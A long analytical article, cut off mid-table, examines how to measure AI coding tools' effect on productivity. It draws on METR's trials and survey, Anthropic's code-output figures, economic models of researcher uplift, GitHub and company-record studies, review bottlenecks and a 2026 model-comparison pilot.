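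Deng considers the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive each person was, partly because GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than people did. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it had no access to later sessions in which somebody might have undone the work. Its estimates also assumed a generic experienced engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would have been quicker. When Deng asked several of them how much Claude Code had sped up their work on particular days, every answer was below the factor calculated from that person's transcripts. If they were overestimating AI's benefit, as the developers in the first trial did, the calculated factors are even further above the true speedup.

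The transcripts also omit work done without Claude Code. Staff member G used it for about 1.3 hours a day and saved about 1.4 hours. If AI didn't speed up the rest of an eight-hour day, G's overall speed multiplier was about 1.2x, well below the 2.1x in the table. The table's figures are only soft upper bounds on overall speedup, because AI could in principle have helped even more with work outside Claude Code, although Deng doubts it did for these seven people.

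One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that about three and a half of them would never have existed without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

### Speed and value

METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. A buyer who would otherwise have chosen the Toyota gets a nicer car, but hasn't saved the full former price of a Cadillac.

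Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week uses an agent to build an interactive dashboard for their data. It takes 2 hours and would have taken 30 by hand, so without AI the researcher would have settled for a few charts. AI makes no difference to the other 38 hours of work. Doing the week's work by hand would have taken 68 hours, which gives a speed multiplier of 1.7x. But the researcher would spend 2 hours on the dashboard and not 30, so it must be worth between 2 and 30 hours of their other work. If it is worth 3 hours, AI has raised the value of the week's work by only 2.5%.

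In a research note published in May 2026, METR (2026) distinguishes AI's uplift on "old tasks", which people would do without AI, from its uplift on "new tasks", which they choose once they have it. Under certain assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's example is an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request and makes no difference to documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. The old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 1.5x.

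The value of the engineer's day must have risen by a factor of between about 1.33 and 1.5. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of tasks and done a third more of everything, so they would have switched to the new mix only if it was worth at least that much. Without AI, they could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but preferred the old mix, so the old mix must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, which limits the gain to a factor of 1.5.

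Cunningham and Whitfill prove the general version in *Formal Uplift* (2026). They assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people spend their time as productively as they can. The second assumption requires people to know how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that if people misjudge this, or use AI partly to learn how it works, the order of the three measures could reverse.

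The range widens as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift would be 1.67x on old tasks and 3x on new ones. METR calculates a value uplift of 2.24x in this case, assuming that value depends on the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. As agents get better, time savings on the work people do with AI are therefore likely to become a worse guide to AI's value.

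As a real example, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. The apps can't have been worth very much to this person, who had built almost none with the previous generation of tools, even though those tools had already made the job much easier. The time saving still looks enormous, because each app would previously have taken months.

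The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory, at Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They based this partly on an 80% reduction in the time taken by the tasks people bring to Claude. METR thinks the 17% figure is probably too high because the calculation applies that reduction to entire categories of work. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a translator without speeding up the rest of the translator's work as much.

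The tasks in METR's randomized trials do not fit neatly into either category. In its survey report, METR suggests that developers in both 2025 trials chose tasks based on a length of time between what the work would take by hand and what it would take with AI. The dashboard takes 30 hours by hand and 2 with AI, but a developer who submits it to a trial has an even chance of being assigned either method, so it would take 16 hours on average. Someone willing to spend 20 hours on it would submit it, even though they would never build it by hand. Someone willing to spend only 5 would build it with AI outside the trial. The trial's tasks therefore match neither the set developers did before AI nor the set they do with it, so its result is not a clean estimate of either bound. This probably mattered less in the first trial, where AI did not seem to change which tasks developers did.

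### The survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey it ran from February to April 2026 and published in May. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

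For this survey, METR used a convenience sample of people it could easily reach through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who finished a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most people or held unusual views. The results are therefore a poor guide to what technical workers in general believe.

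One main question was about speed. The others were about the value of respondents' work with and without AI: how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. METR defined value as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable.

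| | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Speed multiplier, around March 2026 | 3x |
| Value uplift, around March 2026, across three questions | 1.4x to 2x |
| Value uplift recalled for March 2025 | 1.3x |
| Value uplift forecast for March 2027 | 2.5x |

The last two rows come from a question whose median answer for March 2026 was 2x.

Respondents reported greater gains in speed than in value, as METR had expected, but METR was surprised that the difference was not larger. An academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand gets a speed multiplier of 3.9x from that alone, even if the website is nearly worthless. Either the respondents did fairly little such work, or many of them did not fully separate speed from value.

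METR asked about value in several ways, partly to see whether the answers agreed. For example, someone who says they would have needed two months without AI to deliver a month's value should also say they would have produced half as much in one month without it. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, although the correlations between the value measures were moderate. METR also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months, because dividing work among several people is inefficient, but found no clear sign of this.

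METR then gave each response points for contradictions and other signs of carelessness. The most common problem was a breakdown of the working week that added up to far more than 100%. METR removed 10 of the 359 responses. Most of its main results did not depend on how strictly it filtered, although the median speed multiplier could change. These checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. Someone who believes that AI doubles the value of their work, when it really adds 10%, can still answer every question consistently.

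As a rough reality check, METR examined the seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others described agent abilities that did not match METR's own experience. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

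METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other group. METR offers four possible explanations. The employees know that developers overestimated AI in the first trial, so they may have lowered their answers towards the truth, or lowered them too far. They may also do different work from the other respondents, or be less free to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR weakly favours the first explanation. The survey can't distinguish it from the second, because both would produce lower answers and they differ only in what the true gain is.

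### How much to discount self-reports

METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared people's beliefs with experimental measurements of the same thing in the same group. The two differed by about 40 percentage points, and that gap is therefore the main evidence on how far to trust self-reports.

The survey's figure for March 2025 is the most doubtful. The median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3x, which is almost exactly what the developers in the first trial had forecast before METR measured 0.84x. Most respondents probably did not maintain million-line codebases like those in the trial, so AI may have helped them more.

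Correcting the 2026 answers is harder because the result depends on how respondents erred. A speed multiplier of 3x means 67% less time. If respondents overestimated the time saved by the same 40 percentage points as the developers in 2025, AI cut their time by 27%, a multiplier of about 1.4x. If they instead exaggerated the multiplier by the same proportion as those developers, who believed it was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, the corrected figure is about 2x. There is little reason to prefer one correction over the other.

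The gap may also have shrunk as the tools improved. In early 2025, the slowdown was roughly 20 minutes on a typical two-hour task, which is easy to miss when spread over writing prompts, waiting and checking. A developer who gets a day's work from an agent in an hour can badly misjudge both durations and still be right that the agent saved most of the day. Practice might also improve estimates, although the first trial provided little evidence that inexperience caused the mistake. Some respondents may have heard about METR's earlier result and adjusted their answers, as METR's staff perhaps did.

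On the other hand, people who no longer write much code by hand have less recent experience of working without AI to compare with. Running several agents makes it harder to tell how long each task takes, and Cadillac tasks make people more likely to count savings on work they would otherwise have skipped. Subtracting 40 points from every later self-report would be a mistake, but so would assuming that people have become good at estimating their time savings.

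Surveys generally produce higher estimates than experiments. This is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks, because apart from METR's trials, most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys are more recent. If people exaggerate by a constant proportion, the reported increase from 1.3x to 2x in a year should be more reliable than either number. But respondents gave both answers in the same sitting, so anyone who believed that AI had improved would naturally recall a lower figure for the previous year.

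METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticized its reliance on a staff survey, which METR concluded provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing, the coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR now recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than employees.

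Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a larger poll from March 2026, which 130 members of the company's research teams answered. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The question concerned projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cited METR's research on overestimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the claim, taken literally, would mean the models were as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one.

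### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. It gives the earlier period as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, but says that output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

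In a July note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the size of the overstatement and concluded that coding agents alone had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The note gives Kwa's own opinion, and some colleagues disagree with it. METR published it in its *Notes*, which it labels "rough/unpolished".

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. A researcher produces value Y from an amount of code C and an amount of everything else N, such as planning experiments and writing up results:

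Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most value. With this formula, the best share of time to spend coding is always β, however fast coding becomes. N therefore stays the same, and if code output rises by a factor of M, value rises by

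U = M^β

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked. With M equal to 8, researcher uplift U is √8, or 2.83x, so AI is as useful as making researchers 2.83 times as fast at everything they do.

The Cobb-Douglas formula makes a specific assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Kwa relaxes it by introducing the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine. If g is the number of times faster that coding goes per hour, then

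U = [β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The second equation accounts for both the faster coding and any change in the hours people spend on it. Anthropic has not published g, but for any given σ only one value of g would produce eight times as much code, and that value determines U.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
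| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the increase.

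The cancellation is partly a coincidence, which Kwa refers to in the title *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on ln U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up 90% of coding time before AI, for example, developers now write it 9.4 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.1 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.33x. Other plausible splits give up to 2.66x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

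### Where Kwa's argument could fail

The estimate is much more sensitive to β than to σ. In the Cobb-Douglas version, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift above 2x only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. If they spent a quarter, the uplift is about 1.7x. Kwa is unsure about β and says a fuller analysis should vary it. Anthropic's figure also covers everyone who contributes code, so it does not show how much more code the researchers are writing.

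Some of the extra lines may not represent extra work. With β at one half, an uplift of 2x requires a real fourfold increase in code, so the argument has no margin left if AI uses twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. For ten developers in METR's first trial, Kwa calculates that AI-allowed tasks added about 1.83 times as many lines as AI-disallowed ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Applying the central figure to Anthropic lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

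Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the earlier level, and AI was already writing most of the code. Output later rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the earlier level, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier. The argument is good as long as people still trim what the models write. Kwa concedes that researchers may eventually produce too much code to read, and the code could then become more bloated.

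Some of the code may also add features that are barely worth having. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a tool that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Nate Rush thought these problems could be large enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only about 1.6x in Kwa's simplest model.

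The model partly accounts for this, since extra code becomes less valuable as researchers write more of it. But its estimate of the code's value is based on how much time people choose to spend on it. That inference fails if they write code because working with agents is fun or because their employer encourages it. The developers in the first trial kept using AI while it was slowing them down, so people may well misjudge where their time is best spent.

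Kwa's assumption that AI does not affect the rest of the job could be wrong in either direction. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. But Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. If researchers now have to spend more time reviewing, they have less time for the planning and thinking that Kwa assumes they still do.

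Researcher uplift is a different measure from the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with a high estimate of researcher uplift, because progress also depends on computing power. In a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83x for researchers speeds up progress by only 1.77x, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5x.

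## Company and repository records, 2026

Kwa had to work from one figure for one company's code. Two teams of economists had much more detailed records of ordinary programming, one covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and the other about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. Both teams could look beyond the code and check whether more finished software was produced. Nobody had to give up AI, so the records include the keen users METR struggled to recruit. But people were not randomly assigned to use AI or to start at a particular time, so each team had to construct a comparison group.

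### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that work on a task independently and submit a pull request.

The researchers looked in company and repository records for traces of when each developer started using AI tools. Copilot offered only autocomplete in 2022, so a subscription that began that year marks the start of autocomplete use. Claude Code users often add a file called CLAUDE.md to a project to give the agent instructions, and OpenAI's Codex labels its pull requests in a recognizable way.

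Demirer and colleagues then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date. A match from the same year might have been using AI privately. The estimate is the adopter's percentage change in weekly output, relative to the 11 weeks before adoption, minus the match's. These are the results 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

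| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

A release is a packaged, numbered version of the software for people to use. The last column shows only the agents' own submissions, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

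The paper adds the columns for all three generations to reach its headline result, that together they raise commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022 and were already making about 18 commits a week, compared with about 6 for those who later adopted agents. Adding the columns therefore means assuming that autocomplete had the same effect on both groups, which makes the totals less trustworthy than the separate columns.

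The average also weights every developer equally, regardless of output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. This matters because interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. The 16 developers in METR's first trial had averaged about six commits a week on their projects, which would put them in the more active half, where the gains were 62% in the top quarter and 79% in the next.

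The records also provide evidence on whether developers were gaining from better models or from practice, which METR's second trial left open. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits was fairly stable through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. The earliest autocomplete users, whose model did not change during 2022, showed no such rise. This suggests the gains came from better models, although the data cover only about four weeks of Opus 4.5.

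### Two firms, two adoption dates

Chen and Stratton studied companies instead of individuals. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including commits, calendar meetings and updates to tasks tracked in Jira. They estimated AI's effect using staggered difference-in-differences.

Suppose Firm A completes 100 pull requests a month and Firm B completes 80. Firm A adopts coding agents in June. By December, A completes 130 a month and B, still without agents, completes 90. Something other than agents raised B's output by 10, and the method uses that increase as an estimate of what A would have gained anyway. It credits the agents with the other 20 of A's 30 extra pull requests, or 20% of A's original output. A's higher starting output doesn't matter, because the method compares only the changes.

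"Staggered" means that firms adopt at different times. If firm B adopts agents in January, researchers can compare its change with that of firms that have not adopted them yet. Firm A, which already uses agents, would be a poor comparison because its engineers may still be getting better at using them, and subtracting A's growth would then hide some of B's gain.

The assumption that both firms would otherwise have followed the same trend may be wrong. If A bought agents because it was about to launch a new product, and would have reached 115 pull requests without them, the agents' true effect is 15 pull requests, not 20.

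Chen and Stratton found that coding assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, though only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised them by 30%, 20% and 23%, and all three effects were significant. But neither kind of tool produced a significant increase in finished work, which they measured by the tasks and larger projects that companies marked as resolved in Jira. For agents, they could rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%.

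*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a November revision that raised that ceiling. The revision used data to August 2026 and a slightly different set of 655 firms. It found that agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved Jira issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the Jira increase borderline. Newer tools or the change of firms may explain the larger effects. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

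### Why faster coding need not mean faster delivery

A hypothetical team has 40 hours a week, and each change takes 3 hours to write and 1 hour for a colleague to review. The team delivers 10 changes a week, spending 30 hours on writing and 10 on reviewing. AI then halves the writing time.

If the team keeps the same 10 hours a week for review, it writes 20 changes but still delivers 10, and the queue grows by 10 every week. If it moves people from writing to reviewing, it can deliver 16 changes a week, or 60% more, at 2.5 hours per change. If the AI's code is also harder to check, so that each review takes 1.5 hours, the team delivers about 13, or 33% more. In all three cases, the person writing the code spends half as long on each change.

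Modest gains in delivery therefore don't contradict large savings on single tasks. METR's trials timed a developer's own work on an issue, including fixes after review, but not the reviewer's hours or the wait for review. A similar trial on this team would find a cut of about 50% in developer time, whatever happened to the review queue. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, which discusses how little of the gain reaches released software, quotes Demirer on reports of developers finishing a day's work in minutes.

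The company records fit the less favourable versions of the example. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November figures, the time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review, with labour falling by an estimated 22.7% in coding and rising by an estimated 43.4% in review.

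Hiring more reviewers may not help much. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, whereas the share would have been 17.2% if reviewers had been picked at random. New employees need time to gain that knowledge. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing.

Some of the delay is presumably useful. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, which suggests that reviewers were catching the additional mistakes. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams were approving AI code with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still noted that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages and that companies paying for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined.

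*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% described the same problem, calling review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it is much weaker evidence than the company records in this section.

Demirer and colleagues express the idea as a formula. If output at one stage of production rises by a factor G, and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by

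G_next = [θ·G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage responds to small increases in what it receives from the previous stage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which Kwa also used. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ −3. A low σ means extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to that figure, and then to each result in turn, gives increases of 54% in files (51% measured), 30% in commits (36%), 19% in pull requests (11%), 13% in repositories (14%) and 9% in releases (10%). With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase files by only 59% and releases by about 9%, barely more than autocomplete did.

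Interactive agents exceeded both ceilings, with 187% more files and 20% more releases. If the formula is roughly right, the agents must be helping with later stages as well as writing code, so the bottleneck can move as the tools improve. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. It also has two adjustable numbers, which makes it fairly easy to fit a smooth curve to five points.

### Who adopts AI, and when

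Records of ordinary work have a selection problem of their own, because firms and developers choose when to adopt AI. A firm may buy AI agents as it starts to expand, and a developer may install one at the start of a big project. The extra output from the expansion or the project would then look like an effect of AI.

Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of a firm's adoption depends largely on procurement. Companies gather information, wait for security and legal approval and run a small pilot, and how long this takes plausibly has little to do with how fast they are growing. The argument is good for firms that adopt a few months apart, but weaker for a start-up that adopts two years before a bank, since the two firms' output might have diverged anyway.

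Chen and Stratton found almost no change in total employment after firms adopted agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. If firms tended to adopt agents just as they were expanding, their headcounts should have risen faster than those of other firms, so this result is some evidence against that. However, expansion and AI-related job cuts may have cancelled out.

Other errors would make AI look less useful than it is. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, the company that supplied the records, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from a firm's first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Engineers already using personal accounts would raise output before that date, and those who ignored the licence would show no gain from AI after it. Chen and Stratton think the engineers who ignored the licence are probably why their estimates are at the low end of recent research.

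For individual developers, the main risk of bias is that people try new tools when they are busy. Commits rose by 259% in the first week after developers adopted an agent, which shows how strong this effect can be. Requiring each matched developer to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date removes some of the bias, and adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. But those trends can't rule out the possibility that an adopter began a new project in the same week as the tool.

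Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for two products that are not AI coding tools, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (a tool that packages software so that it runs the same way everywhere). After people adopted either product, they had a burst of activity that soon faded. The long-run increase in commits was 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may help people work faster. Even if the whole Docker figure is bias, subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents leaves 86%.

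The effect on releases is less certain. It was 29% for Claude Code but about zero for both Copilot's interactive agent and Codex. Most developers had made no releases in the weeks before adoption, so the analysis excluded them because they had no baseline for calculating a percentage change. That left only 2,800 of about 17,000 Claude Code users.

As a further check, Demirer and colleagues compare their autocomplete result with the randomized experiments that Cui and colleagues ran on the same tool, and consider the two consistent. The agreement is loose, since the experiments found 26% more pull requests and 14% more commits, while the GitHub records show 11% more pull requests and 36% more commits. The experiments' estimates are imprecise enough to be compatible with the GitHub figures, but that imprecision also makes them a weak test.

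Neither study can show what AI would do for people who have not adopted it. Commits rose by 199% among Claude Code users and by 43% among users of Copilot's interactive agent, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or had attracted better programmers. The public records also identify only about a quarter of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent in November 2025, though they capture 73% of the use by the people they identify.

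### More code, or more software?

Counts of code can rise without adding value, which is why METR timed tasks instead. Line counts are the worst of these measures. The adopters in the GitHub study changed an average of about 26,000 lines a week even before they had agents. Nobody types that much, so the total must include copied or automatically generated files.

Demirer and colleagues accept that wordy AI code could inflate counts of lines and perhaps files, but argue that it can't inflate counts of commits, pull requests or releases. Developers might also split their work into smaller commits. Demirer and colleagues reply that this would make the decline across stages look less steep than it is, and that lines per commit did not fall.

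Neither reply is entirely convincing. Splitting commits shrinks the gap between lines and commits but widens the gap between commits and releases, which is the one that matters for whether more software reaches users. If AI writes longer code, lines per commit could also stay the same or rise while each commit accomplishes less. Some of the drop from 109% more commits to 20% more releases may therefore come from commits that each accomplish less, rather than from human bottlenecks.

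By contrast, the number of releases can understate a project's output. A project that publishes monthly will have the same number of releases even if each one contains twice as many improvements.

Chen and Stratton faced the same difficulty with Jira issues, which might have become larger once agents could handle more. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average prediction did not change after adoption. This is a useful check on the work companies planned, but it may miss extra work that an agent made easy and nobody wrote into the issue.

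App store data come closer to measuring value because they show whether anybody wants the result. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. An app that somebody builds for their own use can also be worth having without any ratings, but it would be hard to argue that AI had doubled the value of new iPhone software.

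### From output back to hours

Both studies count what people finished in a week or month, whereas METR wanted to know how long a given task takes. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many hours people worked and whether the items they finished stayed the same size.

GitHub records don't show how many hours developers work, which is a serious gap. Many open-source developers work when they feel like it, and someone who enjoys using an agent may spend more evenings programming. A developer who doubled their commits by working twice as long would look the same in these records as one who doubled their speed.

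Company staff have steadier hours, so a rough conversion is more reasonable. The November figures from Woodruff give three quite different answers for the same firms, assuming that the estimates of labour correspond to hours and that total labour stayed the same:

| | Implied change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Coding labour per pull request | −43% |
| Coding and review labour per pull request | −26% |
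| Coding and review labour per resolved issue | −12% |

The first row, which combines 22.7% less coding labour with 35.7% more pull requests, is the closest to what METR measured. The last row is closer to what an employer would notice.

Even the first row compares different pull requests before and after adoption. Some of the later pull requests will be work that nobody would have done by hand, and agents may have taken over the easy changes while making little difference to the hard ones. Despite an average cut of 43%, experts could still be slower with AI on the most difficult issues in code they know well. Detecting that would require comparing similar tasks done with and without AI.

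## METR's measurements in November 2026

Company and repository records show what people produced after adopting AI, but those people chose their own work. In a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave all participants the same task and an AI model to use. They randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available in February.

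Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, run faster. The task is a small piece of real AI research engineering. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. METR published the result in its *Notes*, which get less review than its research posts.

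### Comparing times at equal performance

Bravansky and Mahamud could have compared the two groups' scripts after eight hours, but the difference in running time would be hard to interpret. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes at first, and people with Opus 4.6 get it down to 20 minutes while people with Fable 5 get it down to 17. The second script is 15% quicker, but removing the last three minutes may have been easy or extremely hard.

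The pilot's measure avoids this by asking how long each group took to reach the same point. If P(t) is a group's performance after t hours of active work, the calculation finds the time t* at which

P_Fable(t*) = P_Opus(8)

and the speedup is 8/t*. With t* at about 4.4 hours, that gives 1.8x.

The figure applies to one level of performance. If both groups spent their first hour reading the script, the speedup for small, early improvements would be closer to 1x. The speedup could be much larger for improvements that would have taken people with Opus 4.6 several days to find.

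As in METR's earlier trials, only active work counts, so an agent can run overnight without using up any of the eight hours. The 1.8x figure therefore measures the saving in people's working hours, not how much sooner the job finished. It also excludes the cost of computing power, which matters to an AI company whose researchers are waiting for chips.

### What the design fixes

Becker and colleagues had blamed the second trial's problems mainly on developers who refused to work without AI, which nobody in the pilot had to do. Some developers may still dislike going back to a model from early in the year, but fewer should refuse or quit, because that is a much smaller sacrifice than writing everything by hand.

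METR chose the task, so participants also could not hold work back. The outcome is how fast the script runs, so wordy code does not count as extra output. But a speed test needs a rule that the script must still train the model properly, or participants could get a faster time by skipping part of the training.

Capping active time gives every participant the same amount of working time, but someone still has to separate work from waiting. Errors in that step cancel out of the ratio if everyone forgets to count the same share of their short check-ins with an agent. But if people using Fable 5, the newer model, forget a larger share, perhaps because it works alone for longer, it will look better than it is.

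Comparing two models also lets researchers hide which one participants are using, whereas participants always know whether they have AI at all. Researchers could put both models behind the same plain interface. Regular users might recognize a model from its style, but hiding it imperfectly would still reduce the influence of participants' expectations.

### What it gives up

The pilot cannot show how much either model helps compared with having no AI, because its result is equally compatible with Opus 4.6 slowing people down or speeding them up. If Opus 4.6 had slowed people to 0.84x their speed without AI, as the tools in METR's first trial did, Fable 5 would bring them to about 1.5x. If Opus 4.6 had tripled their speed, Fable 5 would bring them to about 5.4x.

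It also used only one task. Adding participants would make the estimate for this script more precise but would not show how much the result varies between scripts, let alone between kinds of research. For example, Fable 5 might happen to use a trick that suits this script. A confidence interval calculated from the spread between participants does not include the uncertainty from variation between scripts.

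The task probably suits recent models, because an agent can run the script, read the time and try again without asking anybody. Ten days earlier, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported METR's latest tests of models working alone. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential improvement in some capabilities but weaker results on work that needs judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

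Work that passes an automatic check can still fail human review. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, reports that in a March 2026 study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written pull requests that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Fable 5 may therefore add much less to choosing a research direction or maintaining a large project than its 1.8x speedup at making a script faster suggests.

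### Chaining one model to the next

If METR repeats the experiment whenever a better model appears, it could try to multiply the results into a long-run trend. The arithmetic is sound when the middle model cancels out:

(T_Opus / T_Fable) × (T_Fable / T_next) = T_Opus / T_next

Here T is the time people need with each model. T_Fable has to be the same quantity in both fractions, which requires the same task, similar participants and the same level of performance.

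The pilot's own measure breaks the last of these conditions. It sets the target at whatever the older model's users achieve in eight hours, so the target rises with every new comparison. In this invented example, the successor is a model that replaces Fable 5:

| | Hours to match Opus 4.6's eight-hour result | Hours to match Fable 5's eight-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 8 | 30 |
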